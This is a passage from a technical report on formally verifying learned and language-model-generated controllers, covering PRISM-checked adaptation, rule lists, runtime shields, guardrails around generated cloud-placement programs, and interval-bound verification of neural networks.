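Unlike the learner in the DeltaIoT experiments, which selected what to verify, the learner in *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning* (Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan, 2020) selects the adaptation itself, and a model checker can reject it. The case study is a science fair in L'Aquila, Italy, with about 25,000 visitors. Battery-powered sensors at three venues and two car parks count arrivals and departures, and displays direct visitors to free spaces. The sensors can make decisions themselves, report to one central controller, or report to several local controllers. The managing system switches between these three architectural patterns to save energy and keep the number of messages between 2,500 and 3,000.

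Every minute, neural networks forecast the system's energy use, message traffic and sensor activity for the next ten minutes. Q-learning proposes a pattern based on the energy and traffic forecasts. A generator then builds a Markov model of the network under that pattern, and PRISM computes the expected energy use and number of messages over the ten minutes. If both are within their limits, the system applies the pattern and Q-learning receives a reward. Otherwise Q-learning receives a penalty and has to propose again, so it gets feedback on a bad choice without the system having to try it.

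Cámara and colleagues simulated 24 hours of the fair with each method. The utility score in the table rewards savings and penalises violations.

| Method | Utility | Energy violations | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with model checking | 355 | 2 | 23 |
| Q-learning alone | 273 | 8 | 25 |
| Model checking alone | 218 | 25 | 29 |
| Best fixed pattern | 187 | 0 | 90 |

The combination scored 63% higher than model checking alone. The paper reports that it also scored 39% higher than Q-learning alone, but the scores in the results table give 30%. A decision took about two seconds on average, and each check took about one. PRISM rejected about one proposal per decision on average, and at most six. Since there are only three patterns, Q-learning must have proposed a pattern again at least once after PRISM had rejected it. The paper does not describe a fallback for when all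 three patterns fail.

The veto removed most energy violations but hardly any traffic violations. If the counts refer to the day's 144 ten-minute periods, as the figures suggest, traffic was outside its limits in 16% of them. Traffic violations may have persisted partly because PRISM checked only *expected* values, which can meet a limit even when many individual periods exceed it. The forecasts may also have been wrong, or no pattern may have met the limits at the time. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

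### Rule lists that PRISM verifies on each new map

The rule-list system of Arya and colleagues (October 2026) combines a learned component with probabilistic checking. Its controllers must also work in environments that differ in size and layout, such as buildings with different floor plans. A language model writes a rule list once, and PRISM verifies it again on each new map before the robot starts.

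The rules use features that make sense on any map. One rule allows every move that brings the robot closer to its next goal without hitting a wall, entering a goal out of turn, or risking a slip into the moving obstacle's path. In each state, the first rule that allows at least one move determines which moves are allowed. The prompt permits only the numbers 0 and 1 in conditions, so that the language model cannot hard-code the coordinates of one map.

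A rule may allow several moves, so the list is a *permissive strategy*, which fixes the allowed actions in each state but not the choice among them. PRISM blocks all other moves in the model and computes the worst case over the remaining choices. If two allowed moves lead to the goal with probabilities 0.85 and 0.81, the worst case is 0.81, so any way of choosing between them meets a threshold of 0.8. If the rule also allowed a third move with probability 0.75, the list would fail, even if the robot would never choose that move. The system therefore verifies and deploys a *frozen* list, which keeps only the first allowed move in a fixed order of preference.

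Before each run, the managing system checks its current list and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise, it compares the lists in its library. For each list, it takes the requirement closest to failing and calculates the margin between the worst-case probability and the threshold. It picks the list with the largest such margin and deploys it if it passes. If that list fails, the language model writes a new one for this map and the three small maps on which the best stored list was developed. If the new list passes, the system adds it to the library. In the example with a worst-case probability of 0.793 against a threshold of 0.8, the model wrote a list that reached 0.822.

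The language model revises its rule lists using feedback drawn from PRISM's results. For up to three failed requirements, the feedback gives the states from which a run is most likely to go irreversibly wrong, the rule that applied there, and the risk of each move. One early list had a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the first leg, below the required 0.7. The feedback included a cell where the rule allowed only a move down, with a 15% chance of slipping into the obstacle. The language model then added a condition that excludes such moves everywhere. The feedback always leaves out the best move because the language model might simply copy it. After several rounds, a search tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or swapping two, and keeps those that improve the margins.

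The next table gives *verified coverage*, the percentage of test environments on which a controller passed. None of these environments was available during generation or training. The learned baselines are reinforcement-learning policies and decision trees fitted to optimal strategies on small instances.

| Benchmark | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
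| Random grids | 91.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 77.0 |
| Grids with a common layout pattern | 89.4 | 68.1 | 94.4 | 60.2 |
| Long Pac-Man games | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mars rover scheduling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These results depend heavily on the features, which Arya and colleagues wrote by hand for each benchmark. On random grids, decision trees passed on 57.7% of maps with these features but only 1.2% with raw coordinates.

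Feedback from PRISM also helped the language model. With Claude Haiku 5.5, coverage on random grids fell from 91.3% to 77.0% when the language model started afresh each time instead of receiving PRISM's results. Its first answer, without feedback or repair, passed on only half of the random grids it had been shown.

In the Pac-Man benchmark, the controller must keep the probability of being caught at or below 0.56. The language models wrote rules for games of length 14 to 18, and no controller passed beyond length 20. At length 50, the best policy's probability of being caught is only 0.009 below the threshold, so a rule list has to be almost optimal to pass. At length 100, the full model was too large to build, and it is unknown whether any policy could pass.

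In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has a language model write the weights of a small neural network instead of rules, then checks the resulting policy with Storm. In one run, the language model edited the network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met its safety requirement. It met the requirement again after the language model received one round of feedback from Storm. A few wrong actions can be enough to break a requirement if they occur in certain states. Of six policies written for two transport jobs, four also completed three jobs with probability 1 and two did not, so a policy that passes on one task needs a new check on the next.

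### When no list passes, and what the checks cost

Arya and colleagues' system postpones the run by default if generation fails. They tested it on 36 grid-world runs with each of three starting libraries. Stored lists were enough for 30 or 31 of the runs, and generation raised this to 34 or 35. An acceptable strategy existed for every postponed run, but the language model had not found it. On 36 shorter Pac-Man games, stored lists were enough for 23, and all 13 generation attempts failed.

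PRISM can also compute a strategy for the new environment directly, which succeeds whenever an acceptable strategy exists and the model is small enough. In practice, this fallback works only for a single requirement, because PRISM does not export strategies that must meet several requirements at once. It can therefore be used for Pac-Man and the rover but not for the grid worlds.

Verifying one stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. On the grid worlds, computing a strategy directly took 15 to 103 times as long as verifying a list, but was still faster than generating one. A new list therefore saves time only if the system reuses it. The time saved made up for the generation time after about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14.

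A robot can wait for a verified plan, but the web service cannot postpone its customers' requests. Generation would take almost three of its five-minute decision intervals, and the service would have to run another configuration in the meantime. Even running all 20 servers would need verification, since that configuration fails when demand exceeds 2,000 requests a second. The library must also stay small, because checking 111 lists at 2.7 seconds each takes the full five minutes.

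### From "accepted" to "the requirement holds"

Calinescu and colleagues wrote that run-time verification provides "irrefutable proof" that the selected reconfiguration steps are correct. But the proof is about the model, and it applies to the running system only if the model is accurate, the property expresses the requirement, the solver is sound, the information about the system's state is correct, and the decision arrives in time.

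#### An accurate model

A model with the right averages can still give badly wrong probabilities. In *Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems*, Paterson and Calinescu (2018) built a travel application from six real web services and measured their response times. A standard continuous-time Markov model, fitted to the mean times, predicted that the application would answer 41.5% of requests within one second, but the actual figure was 16.4%. For one type of request, the model predicted 36.3%, but none finished in time. An operator who relied on the model could have signed an SLA that the application could not meet.

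The error came from assuming that response times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most likely. Suppose a service always takes at least 0.7 seconds and averages 0.9. An exponential distribution with that mean gives a 54% chance of an answer within 0.7 seconds, when the true chance is zero. Paterson and Calinescu replaced each state modelled this way with several states that reproduce the minimum delay and the measured spread. This reduced prediction errors by 84 to 90% for the travel application and by 95 to 97% for a university's IT support system.

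Their method still requires response times to be independent, which may be false if two services share a server. The login example similarly assumes that the primary and backup fail independently. If the backup succeeds on only 90% of the calls it receives after the primary has failed, perhaps because both use the same network, the overall probability drops to 0.998 and the requirement is not met. More observations of each provider separately would not reveal this dependence.

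One response is to verify against a range of environments. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention work that treats a cloud system's environment as an opponent in a *stochastic game*, so that the result holds for the worst behaviour the model allows. The result does not cover situations the model leaves out. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Proma and colleagues (2026) extend the model when a system meets a situation outside the conditions it was designed for, and then verify it again. They describe their results as preliminary. An accurate model can also become outdated, which is a problem for any guarantee that relies on past data.

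#### A property that expresses the requirement

The verifier checks only the property it is given, which in the science-fair study concerned expected values. A more precise property avoids this problem. For the web service, the model can include a counter of violated minutes that stops at 44. With 20 server counts and 10 load levels, this gives 20 × 10 × 45 = 9,000 states, which is small for a model checker. The property can then state that the counter stays below 44 until the end of the month with probability at least 0.99.

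Simulation can also estimate more than averages. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) covers quantiles, such as the latency that 99% of requests stay below, and the conditional value at risk, which is the mean of the worst outcomes. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of a whole estimated distribution at once. With 18,445 independent runs, every estimated probability of staying below a given value is within one percentage point of the truth, at 95% confidence. People still have to review whether customers care about the property, because no tool can establish that.

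#### A sound solver

Model checkers can compute wrong probabilities. The most common algorithm, value iteration, starts from an estimate of zero and improves it step by step until two successive estimates are close together. Suppose a service breaks down with probability 0.000001 in each minute, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. The probability that it eventually breaks down is 0.5. But the first step of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.000001. If the algorithm is set to stop when the estimate changes by less than 0.00001, it stops after this step and returns 0.000001 instead of 0.5.

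*Interval iteration* avoids this by computing a second sequence that starts at 1 and falls. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the algorithm stops only when they are close together. In the example, they are still almost 1 apart after the first step, so the algorithm continues. Arya and colleagues use interval iteration and accept a rule list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold. If the threshold lies between the bounds, they use another sound method or exact fractions.

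Rounding and programming errors can still make the bounds wrong. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode of another sound algorithm contained an omission that caused problems on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. Their machine-checked proof of interval iteration covers the low-level code and its rounding, and the resulting program was about as fast as established tools. The proof does not cover steps outside the central algorithm, such as translating a rule list into PRISM's language. Arya and colleagues tested their translation on small models and compared PRISM's results with those of a second checker. The results agreed to within 0.000001, which is good evidence but not a proof.

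#### The correct state

A rule list uses the robot's position, the goals it has reached and the position of the moving obstacle. If a sensor reports the obstacle one cell away from its true position, the robot may make a move that the verified list would not have allowed had the reading been correct. The map could also be missing a wall. Arya and colleagues assume exact models, and their guarantees hold only for those models.

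The system can instead verify an option from every state that is consistent with the measurements. In the small model introduced at the start, four servers are enough at low load but not at high load. If the measurements don't distinguish between the two loads, only the eight-server option passes verification in both cases. The system then runs four more servers than it needs whenever load is low. If measurement errors continue during the run, the model must include them too, which makes it larger and slower to check.

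#### A decision in time

Traffic may change while the verifier is working, and new servers need two minutes to start. The model should therefore start from the states that are possible when the change takes effect, not from the state at the time of measurement. Formulas derived in advance reduce the delay, and so does *incremental verification*, which recalculates only the parts of a model affected by a change. Calinescu and colleagues report that this technique made checks up to two orders of magnitude faster. Restricting the controller also helps, because it makes the model smaller. The Pac-Man model of length 100 was too large to build until a rule list removed most of the moves, which left 14.1 million states, few enough to check. For decisions that leave no time for even a short check, engineers can compute the permitted actions before deployment and store them in a shield.

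## Blocking adaptations that could break a requirement

A *shield* sits between the controller and the system and replaces or removes every action it cannot certify. The verified rule lists of the previous section are themselves controllers, whereas a shield works with any controller, even one that is still learning. Engineers used shields for other software before Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; conference version 2018).

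### Computing the permitted actions

A shield has to look further ahead than the next state. A car speeding towards a cliff has not crashed yet, but beyond a certain point no braking will stop it in time. States from which the controller can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation are *dangerous*, and the standard algorithm finds them by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the requirement.
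2. Mark every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, permit exactly those actions that lead to another unmarked state however the environment responds.

Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. A system that starts in an unmarked state therefore stays in unmarked states, whatever policy the controller uses to choose among the permitted actions.

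Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out at all times. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again. Both limits follow from a model with 602 states (100 water levels for each of six valve conditions, plus two special states), and neither was written into the specification.

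One special state stands for violations, and the other for observations that the model rules out, such as a sudden loss of 5 litres. The algorithm counts reaching the second state as a success for the controller because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real tank springs a leak.

A shield for the web service needs similar assumptions. Suppose that traffic never exceeds 2,000 requests a second and rises by at most 300 within any seven minutes. Seven minutes is the time from one decision until servers ordered at the next one are running. At 1,150 requests a second, traffic could reach 1,450 in that time, so the shield requires at least 15 servers. If the learned controller proposes 12, the shield orders 15. Without the limit of 2,000, every state would be dangerous. This shield guarantees enough capacity, but to guarantee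 latency the operator must also assume that a server handling up to 100 requests a second answers them on time.

### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the term *pre-shielding* when the shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. In *post-shielding*, the controller chooses freely and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At 1,150 requests a second, a pre-shield would let the web service's controller choose any number of servers from 15 to 20, and a post-shield would replace a choice of 12 with 15.

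Both kinds of shielding prevent the same violations, but they affect learning differently. Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the learner, which can pick the permitted action with the highest expected return. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, which *masked* versions of several common algorithms do. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single command to generate a PRISM model of a grid-world environment, and trains a masked learner behind the resulting shield. Users don't have to write or read the model, although the guarantee depends on it.

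Post-shielding also works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. During training, though, developers must decide which action to credit with the reward. If the learner proposes 12 servers and the system runs 15, crediting the result to 12 teaches the learner that 12 is a good choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the shield stays in place, since it will always turn 12 into 15. They also discuss penalising the proposal, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield must remain after training. The review recommends crediting the action the system carried out.

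Shields can speed up learning. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. According to the review, shields can also slow learning, because a learner may need to experience unsafe states to learn its task.

### Absolute and probabilistic shields

The algorithm above produces an *absolute* shield, which treats the environment as an opponent and ignores how likely each event is. This can be too strict. For example, if each of 20 servers has a tiny chance of crashing, they could all crash at once, so no action can guarantee that two keep running.

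A *probabilistic* shield allows some risk. As the review defines it, the shield permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps after that action is at most ε. The horizon h is finite because an event with a constant chance per step, however small, becomes certain in the long run.

As with other guarantees for single decisions, the total risk can exceed this limit. Suppose that running fewer servers carries a 0.1% risk of a violation in each decision interval, running more carries none, and ε is 1%. The shield permits the risky choice every time, because the controller could avoid all risk afterwards, and 288 such choices in a day give a 25% chance of a violation. The review acknowledges this problem but favours the design because shields that take past risks into account tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

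Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no probabilistic shield can both guarantee the risk limit and leave every safe policy alone. An absolute shield, by contrast, never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Suppose a coin toss sends the system to one of two states. In each state, the controller can take a harmless action or one that causes a violation, and the requirement allows violations with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action only after heads is safe, and so is one that takes it only after tails. A shield that leaves both policies alone must permit the harmful action in both states, so it also permits a policy that always takes the harmful action and causes a violation with probability 1.

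The shield observes only part of the situation, so it must make assumptions about the rest. Heck and colleagues' *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst and keeps the guarantee, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as an absolute shield. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its guarantee is weaker. A third design starts out strict and permits more as it processes recorded runs, without ever exceeding the risk limit, but it may need many recordings before it permits much.

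### A shield against endless backlog in a GPU cloud

Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, shield a simulated platform that rents out GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. In each step, a learned controller sets a price and a target number of servers. Some customers send less work when the queue grows, but others respond only to the price. With the paper's parameters, these delay-insensitive customers send

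5.6/P − 0.5

units of work per step at price P, and S servers process 0.8S units. The platform has at most four servers, so it can process 3.2 units. At a price of 1, the delay-insensitive customers alone send 5.1, and the backlog grows by at least 1.9 units in every step for as long as the price stays there. Adding servers cannot help, because all four are already included.

The shield therefore requires delay-insensitive demand to stay at or below 95% of capacity. Two servers process 1.6 units, so this demand can be at most 1.52, and the price must be at least 5.6/2.02, or about 2.77. If the controller proposes two servers at a price of 1.50, the shield leaves the number of servers unchanged and raises the price to 2.77. Newly ordered servers start gradually, and the shield doesn't count them until they are running.

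Prices cannot exceed 6. If even that price is too low to satisfy the rule, the shield sets the price to 6 and orders all four servers as an emergency action.

A surge in demand can make this necessary. If all customers' demand weights triple, delay-insensitive demand becomes 16.8/P − 0.5, and running two servers would require a price of about 8.3. At the maximum price of 6, demand is 2.3 units against a capacity of 1.6, so the backlog grows despite the emergency action. Because only a fifth of the capacity on order starts in each step, the backlog grows for at least four steps if nothing was on order before the surge. To guarantee a certified action when such a surge begins, the platform would have to keep just over three of its four servers running at all times.

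In Yan and colleagues' own test with tripled weights, the shielded controller's actions always satisfied the rule and its backlog stayed bounded, while the unshielded controller's backlog climbed towards the simulation's limit of 50. But the shield in this test used the new weights as soon as the surge began, and a real platform would first have to detect the change. With the old weights, the shield would still accept a price of 2.77 for two servers. At that price, the tripled demand is about 5.6 units, three and a half times the servers' capacity.

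The shield also helped a Q-learning controller during training on steady demand. In evaluation, the average return was 339 with the shield and 31 without it, and the runs with the shield had no unsafe steps. A step is "unsafe" if it breaks the shield's own rule, so this last result mainly confirms that the shield works as designed. The returns are more informative because they combine profit with a penalty for delays beyond customers' targets.

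The theorem concerns backlog, not latency, and proves that the backlog falls whenever it is so large that every delay-sensitive customer has stopped sending work. Under the paper's parameters, with two servers and a price of 2.77, that point corresponds to a wait of about 11 steps. The four groups of delay-sensitive customers have latency targets of 4, 6, 10 and 15 steps, so the platform can miss three of the four targets without contradicting the theorem. If the platform keeps these settings, the model has a single steady state, in which the wait is about 6.8 steps and the two groups with the strictest targets have left. The model also treats work as a fluid that arrives without random variation, and Yan and colleagues note that random arrivals would require a probabilistic or robust certificate instead.

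### HELIOS: generated programs behind fixed rules

Some shields need no search through states, because a few fixed rules are enough for the properties they protect. HELIOS, the system whose placement programs come from a language model, surrounds each program with such rules. The programs place services on two kinds of cloud machine: regular ones, and cheaper *spot* machines that the provider can take back at any time. About 30% of the services are premium, with a higher penalty for violations. Ding and Wang prove four properties for every program, including faulty and malicious ones:

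- No premium service ever runs on a spot machine.
- At most 5% of services move in one five-minute step, which is ten in a fleet of 200.
- Every service fits into the machine's unreserved capacity at the moment of placement.
- The control loop completes every step, even if the program crashes.

The proofs are short because code outside the program enforces each property. For example, the system removes spot machines from the candidates for a premium service before the program ranks the remaining ones. The proof for crashes relies on catching errors, so it doesn't cover a program that runs forever without raising one. Covering that case would also require a time limit.

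The four properties constrain actions, but none of them is the SLO, which a service also misses when its machine is overloaded or when it is restarting or moving. One early program obeyed all the rules but kept moving services off lightly used machines, and 61% of service-steps (one service during one step) violated the SLO. After Ding and Wang corrected an error in the simulator's accounting, the same program still made 4,142 moves and caused violations in 7.5% of service-steps. It was kept out of production because of its simulator scores rather than the rules.

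Ding and Wang measured what the rules contribute by removing them and raising the risk that a provider takes back a spot machine. The table gives results for three simulated days.

| Interruption risk | Cost with rules | Premium violations with rules | Cost without rules | Premium violations without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
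| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

At ten times the normal risk, premium services without the rules were down 97 to 98% of the time. They ran on spot machines that kept disappearing, while the program moved services without limit. With the rules, premium violations stayed at 0.17%. The experiment removed all the rules together, so it cannot show which rule mattered most.

Whether the rules are worth the money depends on how often a crisis occurs. In normal conditions, the system without them costs 70% less and has almost the same violation rate, so an operator who judged the rules by a few calm months of data would probably remove them. Ding and Wang price a violated premium service-step at $5, which makes three days of near-total downtime for 60 premium services cost about $250,000. The rules cost an extra $512 per three days in normal conditions, so they pay for themselves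 if such a crisis happens more than about once in four years.

Even the simulated 0.17% would break the agreement in the running example, where it would total 73 minutes a month.

### Which parts of an SLO a guard can enforce

Some outcomes can be guaranteed, provided the operator can bound the service's capacity and workload. In *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, Tsai (2026) separates a typical latency promise into a deadline for each request and a percentile over all possible runs. A guard can in principle enforce the deadline, because a late request breaks it at a definite moment and the guard can act before then. It cannot enforce the percentile, which no single request breaks, so Tsai only estimates it statistically. The web service's monthly limit is also enforceable in principle, because a month breaks it at the 44th violated minute.

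Tsai's guard protects priority customers of a server that runs a language model. It reserves places for B of their requests in each one-second window and always starts them before other requests. A learned component decides what else to admit, but it cannot use the reserved places. Suppose every request takes at most s seconds of processing, the server handles C requests at once, and the backlog of priority requests never exceeds B. A reserved request then waits at most s seconds for a place to become free, and the server completes all B reserved requests in at most ⌈B/C⌉ rounds (B/C rounded up). Each one therefore finishes within

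s × (1 + ⌈B/C⌉)

With s = 0.66 seconds, C = 4 and B = 4, the limit is 1.32 seconds, however bad the learned component's decisions are. The capacity condition also requires that the server can process B requests per window even if each takes s seconds.

In 40 test runs with a badly calibrated predictor, none of 2,880 priority requests missed a deadline of 1.82 seconds. Without the guard, 86 to 94% missed it. But these runs reserved six places, for which the formula gives a bound of 1.98 seconds. This exceeds the deadline, so the result was measured but not guaranteed by the bound. Tsai acknowledges that only settings with four reserved places and a looser deadline satisfy the bound. Even there, the 0.66 seconds is a measured maximum, not a proved one.

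On a recorded trace of bursty traffic, the guard rejected a third of the priority requests because they exceeded the reservation. Every request it accepted finished on time, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rejected ones.

### Lost performance, missing actions and large models

Protecting against rare events uses extra resources in ordinary conditions. At 1,150 requests a second, the web service's shield requires 15 servers, 25% more than the 12 needed to handle the current load. Tighter assumptions about traffic reduce the number of extra servers, but real traffic is more likely to violate those assumptions.

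The review shows how the shield's effect on performance depends on the accepted risk. A simulated drone delivers packages between buildings, and in each cell of the map the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With an accepted risk of ε = 0 over 20 steps, the shield forced the drone to fly around a building, which lowered its reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from them. It learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield.

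A shield may also have no safe action to permit. An absolute shield always has one if the system started in a safe state and the environment matches the model. A probabilistic shield can run out even then, because chance may take the system to a state where every action exceeds the risk limit. Any shield can run out after an event that its model omitted, such as the GPU platform's surge. The review suggests defining a fallback in advance, which could be a fixed action, such as landing the drone, or the least risky action available. For the web service, the fallback could be to run all 20 servers and reject some requests. The original guarantee doesn't apply while the fallback is in use, so an operator should record how often this happens.

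Probabilistic shields can also take too long to compute for large models, because the time is proportional to the numbers of states, actions and decision steps multiplied together. The single web service with a counter of violated minutes has 9,000 states, 20 actions and 8,640 steps, which require about 1.6 billion evaluations, and an ordinary computer can manage that. The review reports shields for environments with billions of states, but the application with ten services from the start of the report has ten trillion configurations before counting traffic levels, so applying the same method to all ten services together is infeasible.

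Engineers can often leave out of a shield's model whatever does not affect safety. The driving simulation of Alshiekh and colleagues describes the car by its position and heading, but its shield uses only whether a wall is within 60 pixels of the car, and on which side. Computing that shield took two seconds. An operator could similarly build one small shield per service, as long as the services don't compete for the same machines. If they do, ten orders that are each safe alone may together require more machines than are available.

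### Shields learned from data

All these shields need a model of the environment, or at least known limits on it. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, do without one. Their shield, ADVICE, learns from experience which actions are unsafe:

1. The learner runs without protection for 500 to 1,000 episodes.
2. ADVICE labels an action as unsafe if it led directly to a failure, and as safe if it led directly to a goal. It also counts the first action of each episode as safe, and leaves most other actions unlabelled.
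3. A neural network learns to place similar examples close together and to separate safe from unsafe ones.
4. For each new action, ADVICE finds the nearest labelled examples and accepts the action if enough of them are safe.
5. If it rejects the action, it tries a set of alternatives and picks the acceptable one with the highest expected return.

Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer safety violations than with competing methods. The reduction is useful when no model exists, but they do not prove that violations stay below any limit.

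ADVICE does not meet several conditions that the proof for an absolute shield relies on. It labels only the last action before a failure as unsafe, whereas the backward algorithm also finds the earlier states from which failure was already unavoidable. In the cliff example, the labels would cover the moment the car goes over the edge but not the missed chance to brake. The network may generalise to earlier moments, but this is not guaranteed. If ADVICE rejects every alternative, it lets the learner's original action go ahead, even though it has just classified that action as unsafe.

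Running the episodes without protection may also be unacceptable. If an episode for the web service is one month, 500 of them take almost 42 years, and customers would experience every violation. A simulator avoids both problems, but the labels then describe the simulator rather than the real service. Testing the shield on fresh runs could support a statistical bound like the one described earlier, provided the shield stays fixed. After every episode, ADVICE changes the number of safe neighbours it requires, so the operator would have to fix that number before testing.

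Other researchers use data only for the parts of the model they don't know. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible and estimates only their probabilities. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts write a shield with unknown parameters, which the system infers as it runs.

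## Proving properties of the trained policy itself

A shield has to stay in place because the policy behind it may still choose a forbidden action. If engineers can prove that a trained policy never does, they can run it without one. *Neural-network verification* treats the finished network as a fixed formula N and tries to prove a statement of this form:

*For every input x in a region X, the output N(x) satisfies a given condition.*

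For the web service, X could be all measurements with high load, and the condition could be that the controller removes no servers. A proof of this condition covers infinitely many inputs, while a test checks one at a time. The proof applies only to a single decision by a network with fixed weights. The service's behavior over many steps also depends on traffic and server start-up times, so proving properties of that behavior requires a model of both.

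### Interval bounds by hand

Suppose a tiny network controls the web service. Its inputs are the processor load u and the fill level q of the request queue, both between 0 and 1. Its output is

y = ReLU(2u + q − 1) − ReLU(u)

where ReLU(z), the *rectified linear unit*, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The controller adds a server if y is positive and removes one if y is negative. The engineer wants to prove that it always adds a server when u is between 0.6 and 1 and q is between 0.5 and 1.

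*Interval bound propagation* pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

1. 2u + q − 1 lies between 0.7 and 2, and u lies between 0.6 and 1.
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. y therefore lies between 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

This range includes negative numbers, so it does not prove the condition, even though the true minimum of y is 0.1. The bound of −0.3 combines u = 0.6 in one term with u = 1 in the other, but u cannot have both values at once. The method is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that its range contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. If the whole range satisfies the condition, so does the network; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

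*Branch and bound* then splits the region and repeats the check on each part. Halving the range of u at 0.8 settles the upper half, and further halvings at 0.7 and 0.65 settle the rest.

| Range of u | First term at least | Second term at most | y at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

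Since y is positive in all four parts, the controller adds a server everywhere in the region. A verifier can also refute a property by finding a counterexample. At u = 0.6 and q = 0.3, for instance, y is −0.1, so the property fails in any region that includes this point. If the verifier runs out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

Larger networks take longer to verify for two reasons. First, each added input multiplies the number of boxes. Splitting each of 25 inputs into four parts, as the example does with u, gives 4²⁵ boxes, or about 10¹⁵. Second, a ReLU behaves differently for positive and negative inputs. In the example, both ReLUs receive only positive inputs, so y is u + q − 1, and a verifier that tracks this formula finds the minimum of 0.1 without splitting. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the verifier may have to consider both cases.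 For 48 such neurons, there are up to 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but each added layer makes the bounds looser.

Even a successful proof may reveal little about whether the service meets its SLA. Suppose traffic doubles and the service needs 16 servers instead of 8. A controller that adds one server at every decision takes about 40 minutes to reach 16, which uses almost the whole monthly SLA budget of 43.2 minutes.

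### Early proofs for congestion control

Computer networking was a natural place to start because its learned controllers are small and their inputs have a clear meaning. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined three of them: Aurora, which decides how fast a sender sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which picks the quality of the next video segment; and DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs. An earlier version of their tool could find violations within a few steps but could rarely prove that none existed.

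Amir and colleagues' version of Aurora had 30 inputs (three measurements from each of the last ten steps) and one layer of 48 ReLU neurons. One property was that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. To prove it, they used *k-induction*. They chained k copies of the network together and used the verifier to search for k consecutive decisions, from any starting point, that never raise the rate under these conditions. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise the rate at least once in every k decisions. The search is easier because the measurement history moves forward only one step at a time, so consecutive copies share most of their inputs.

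The proof succeeded for k = 2 within seconds. The opposite property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. A stricter property, that Aurora never lowers its rate in excellent conditions, was already known to be false, so Amir and colleagues instead proved a limit on how much it can lower its rate in one step.

They also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and found a difference that reward alone would not have revealed. Some copies lowered the rate reliably only if past measurements stayed within a certain ratio of one another, while others did so only if the measurements stayed below a fixed value.

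### Training with a verifier in the loop

When verification fails, retraining in the same way may produce another controller that fails. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Canopy*, therefore uses the verifier's result during training. It builds on Orca, a learned controller that corrects the *congestion window* suggested by a standard algorithm. This window is the amount of data a sender may have in transit. Orca's network has two layers of 256 neurons and can multiply or divide the suggested window by up to four.

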